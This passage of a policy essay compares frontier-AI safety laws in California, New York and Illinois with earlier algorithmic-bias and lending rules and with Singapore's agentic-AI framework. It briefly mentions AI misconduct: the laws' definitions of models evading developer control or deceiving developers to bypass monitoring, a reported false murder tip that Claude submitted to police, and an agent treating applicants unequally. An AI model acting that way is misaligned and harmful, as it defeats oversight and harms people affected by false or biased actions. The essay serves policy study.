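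AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text that the other two states followed. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

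Each large developer has to publish a safety framework. It explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how it responds to incidents. The developer also has to publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. The laws differ in these respects:

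| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
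| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Illinois audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditor must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the emergency agency and the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

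*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits check whether companies meet their own standards. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes more than half the steps in a test about biological weapons. A model that completes 45% gets no extra safeguards, and the auditor can truthfully report that the developer kept its promise. Even if a model that completes 20% is already dangerous, the audit won't reveal it. New York City's bias audits had a similar gap because the law set no pass mark.

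Illinois did avoid another of the city's problems, which was that employers decided whether the law covered them. A developer has much less room to argue about its revenue or how much computing it used.

### Few of the words come from scoring laws

Wang and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of New York's bill did use the vocabulary of scoring. It defined AI as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", although its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly meant for generative models. The governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, became law in March 2026 and uses California's definition instead.

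That definition covers any machine-based system that can work out from its input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent's emails and bookings are clearly such outputs. Colorado had already used almost the same wording, also taken from the OECD, in its 2024 law on consequential decisions. New York's legislators could therefore replace one borrowed definition with another in about three months, which is poor evidence of lock-in.

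The frontier laws use some familiar terms differently. Developers have to list a model's "intended uses" when they release it, but unlike under the EU's AI Act, the main duties don't depend on those uses. The warehouse firm is a deployer under scoring laws but not under the frontier laws, where to "deploy" a model means to make it available to someone else.

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" is the closest parallel with scoring law. If a model steals $2 billion but a person approved each transfer, the developer could argue that the theft wasn't the kind of unsupervised crime the law describes. A bank makes much the same argument when it says that a loan officer, not the software, refused a loan. The developer's argument might still fail, for instance because the model had also evaded its user's control.

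It is uncertain whether Illinois SB 315 borrowed its yearly audit from New York City's hiring law, though the two requirements look similar. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the third-party audits in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and in a South Carolina law on the design of services for children. Independent audits are common enough in regulation that Illinois could have required one without New York City's example.

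### What the frontier laws leave out

These laws define catastrophic risk partly by what a model does, including actions that only an agent could take, but they impose duties on developers, so the warehouse firm has none under any of them. The developer's safety framework would not cover the agent's unequal requests for forklift certificates either, because such requests fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

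The false murder tip that Claude submitted to the Philadelphia police, which a spam filter caught, would almost certainly fall outside the reporting duty too. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

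The laws come closest to supervising agents in use when the developer is also the user. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it will circumvent oversight. In California and New York, they send the state a summary of these assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These laws therefore bring some scrutiny to agents that do research inside an AI company but none to agents that screen job applicants.

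Wang and colleagues describe rules aimed at general-purpose models as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". That is fair for hiring, where the harm depends on what the employer does, but less fair for weapons, since a developer can test a model for dangerous knowledge before anyone has used it. The two kinds of law overlap so little that a state with only one of them leaves a large gap. New York's act states that its duties add to those under other laws.

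### Where the new auditors may come from

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee evidently didn't expect scoring rules to have built up a workforce that could audit frontier AI developers. In its 2025 analysis of *SB 53*, the committee explained that an audit duty would start only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. At least eleven firms had already audited hiring software by the time of that analysis.

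Legislators later struck the audit from the bill, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations. Industry had heavy influence in those negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That industry was AI development, and bias auditors don't appear to have opposed the audits, so lobbying by the companies that would have been audited is a better explanation for the removals than resistance from an older compliance trade.

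Illinois lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of trade secrets, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* attributes the first two changes to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI, and does not list any bias-audit firm.

There is no clear public evidence yet that firms or staff from bias auditing have moved into auditing frontier developers. The work is quite different. Illinois requires technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and someone who can compare selection rates may not be able to judge a test for help with biological weapons. Checking internal controls is closer to accounting. Experience with uncooperative clients would carry over. Experience with disputes about independence might too, because auditors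 must be screened for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Demand for audits may spread before the first one takes place. A New York senator introduced a bill in May 2026 to add third-party verification to the RAISE Act (reproduced in Smith Moses, 2026). The full title of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes "Independent Evaluation." Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

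The frontier laws could eventually create their own path dependence. Three states now use the same thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the result as a de facto national standard. California's legislators took a precaution that legislators writing scoring laws could copy. Every year from 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

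### Competing or growing together

A count of bills by subject over several years would be the best test of whether scoring laws crowd out others. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms that AI laws address into six categories, including biased decision systems and security threats, but they don't break down their total of 1,200 bills by category. Hadfield says that many of the bills in 2025 were still about algorithmic bias, but bills on other subjects may have been increasing faster.

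State laws offer a rougher test. California and Illinois have both adopted rules on discrimination by AI in hiring, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and both now have frontier laws, which is the opposite of what we would expect under strict crowding-out. Colorado fits that pattern better, because it spent the longest on automated decisions and has no frontier law, though it has passed a chatbot law.

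None of this proves that hiring rules helped California or Illinois write frontier laws, because both kinds of law could have the same causes. Large states with professional legislatures pass more laws on most subjects, and the same voters may want protection from both biased software and dangerous models.

### Singapore begins with the agent

Singapore's government designed its guidance around agents. The digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, but those organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic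 AI*, 2026).

The framework separates what an agent can do, its "action-space", from its autonomy, as one of the schemes for grading permissions does. It also includes whether the agent's actions can be undone. In IMDA's example, an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but an email to an outsider is harder to take back. By that standard, the warehouse agent's discouraging answer about night shifts deserves more attention than its interview bookings, although a law about decisions would hardly cover the answer.

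In one of IMDA's case studies, the business automation company Dayos puts this into practice with an agent that handles its own staff's IT requests. Dayos still uses scores, but it scores types of request rather than people, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

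IMDA also recommends recording how often human reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the warehouse manager approved 200 of the agent's choices in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, the firm would know that the approvals meant very little.

An agent's failures on IT requests are easy to notice because someone who still can't log in will complain at once, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that the agent treated others differently. IMDA's framework lists biased actions, including hiring decisions, among its five main kinds of harm, but its factors for judging an agent's risk don't cover how different groups fare. A firm that followed the framework would still need something like a bias audit.

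Singapore's framework also builds on general AI guidance from 2020, and IMDA writes that older principles such as fairness and accountability still apply but need translating for agents. This is modest support for the view that earlier rules can prepare for later ones, because officials can revise voluntary guidance far more easily than a statute that companies and courts already rely on.

### How quickly lending law changed

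Meanwhile, the federal government has been dismantling disparate impact, one of the oldest parts of scoring law. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop relying on it as far as they legally could, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* lists that order among those behind a change to Regulation B. The CFPB proposed the change in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026.

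The rule deletes the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that this reverses a position nearly fifty years old. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July. By then the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In June, the Justice Department's opinion against the 1978 hiring guidelines extended the retreat from disparate impact to employment.

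The administration needed only a year to remove the fair lending rule, even though it had everything that is supposed to make a rule hard to remove: trained examiners, specialist firms, statistical software, and lenders who had organised their compliance around it. This counts against the argument that scoring rules are too entrenched for governments to replace with something better.

Deleting a rule is easier than replacing it, and the deletion may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the non-profits suing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, argues that the federal government's commitment has changed but the statute and court decisions have not. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. State laws against discrimination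 also remain in force.

The retreat from the effects test weakens the case that scoring rules prepare for agents, because that test was the part that carried over best. Suppose a lending agent asks 30% of Black applicants for extra documents but only 20% of white applicants. Under the effects test, an examiner could ask the lender to justify the difference. Venable reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, such as an email from a manager. The agent may leave a log of every request it made, but the difference could arise without anyone at the lender writing such an email.
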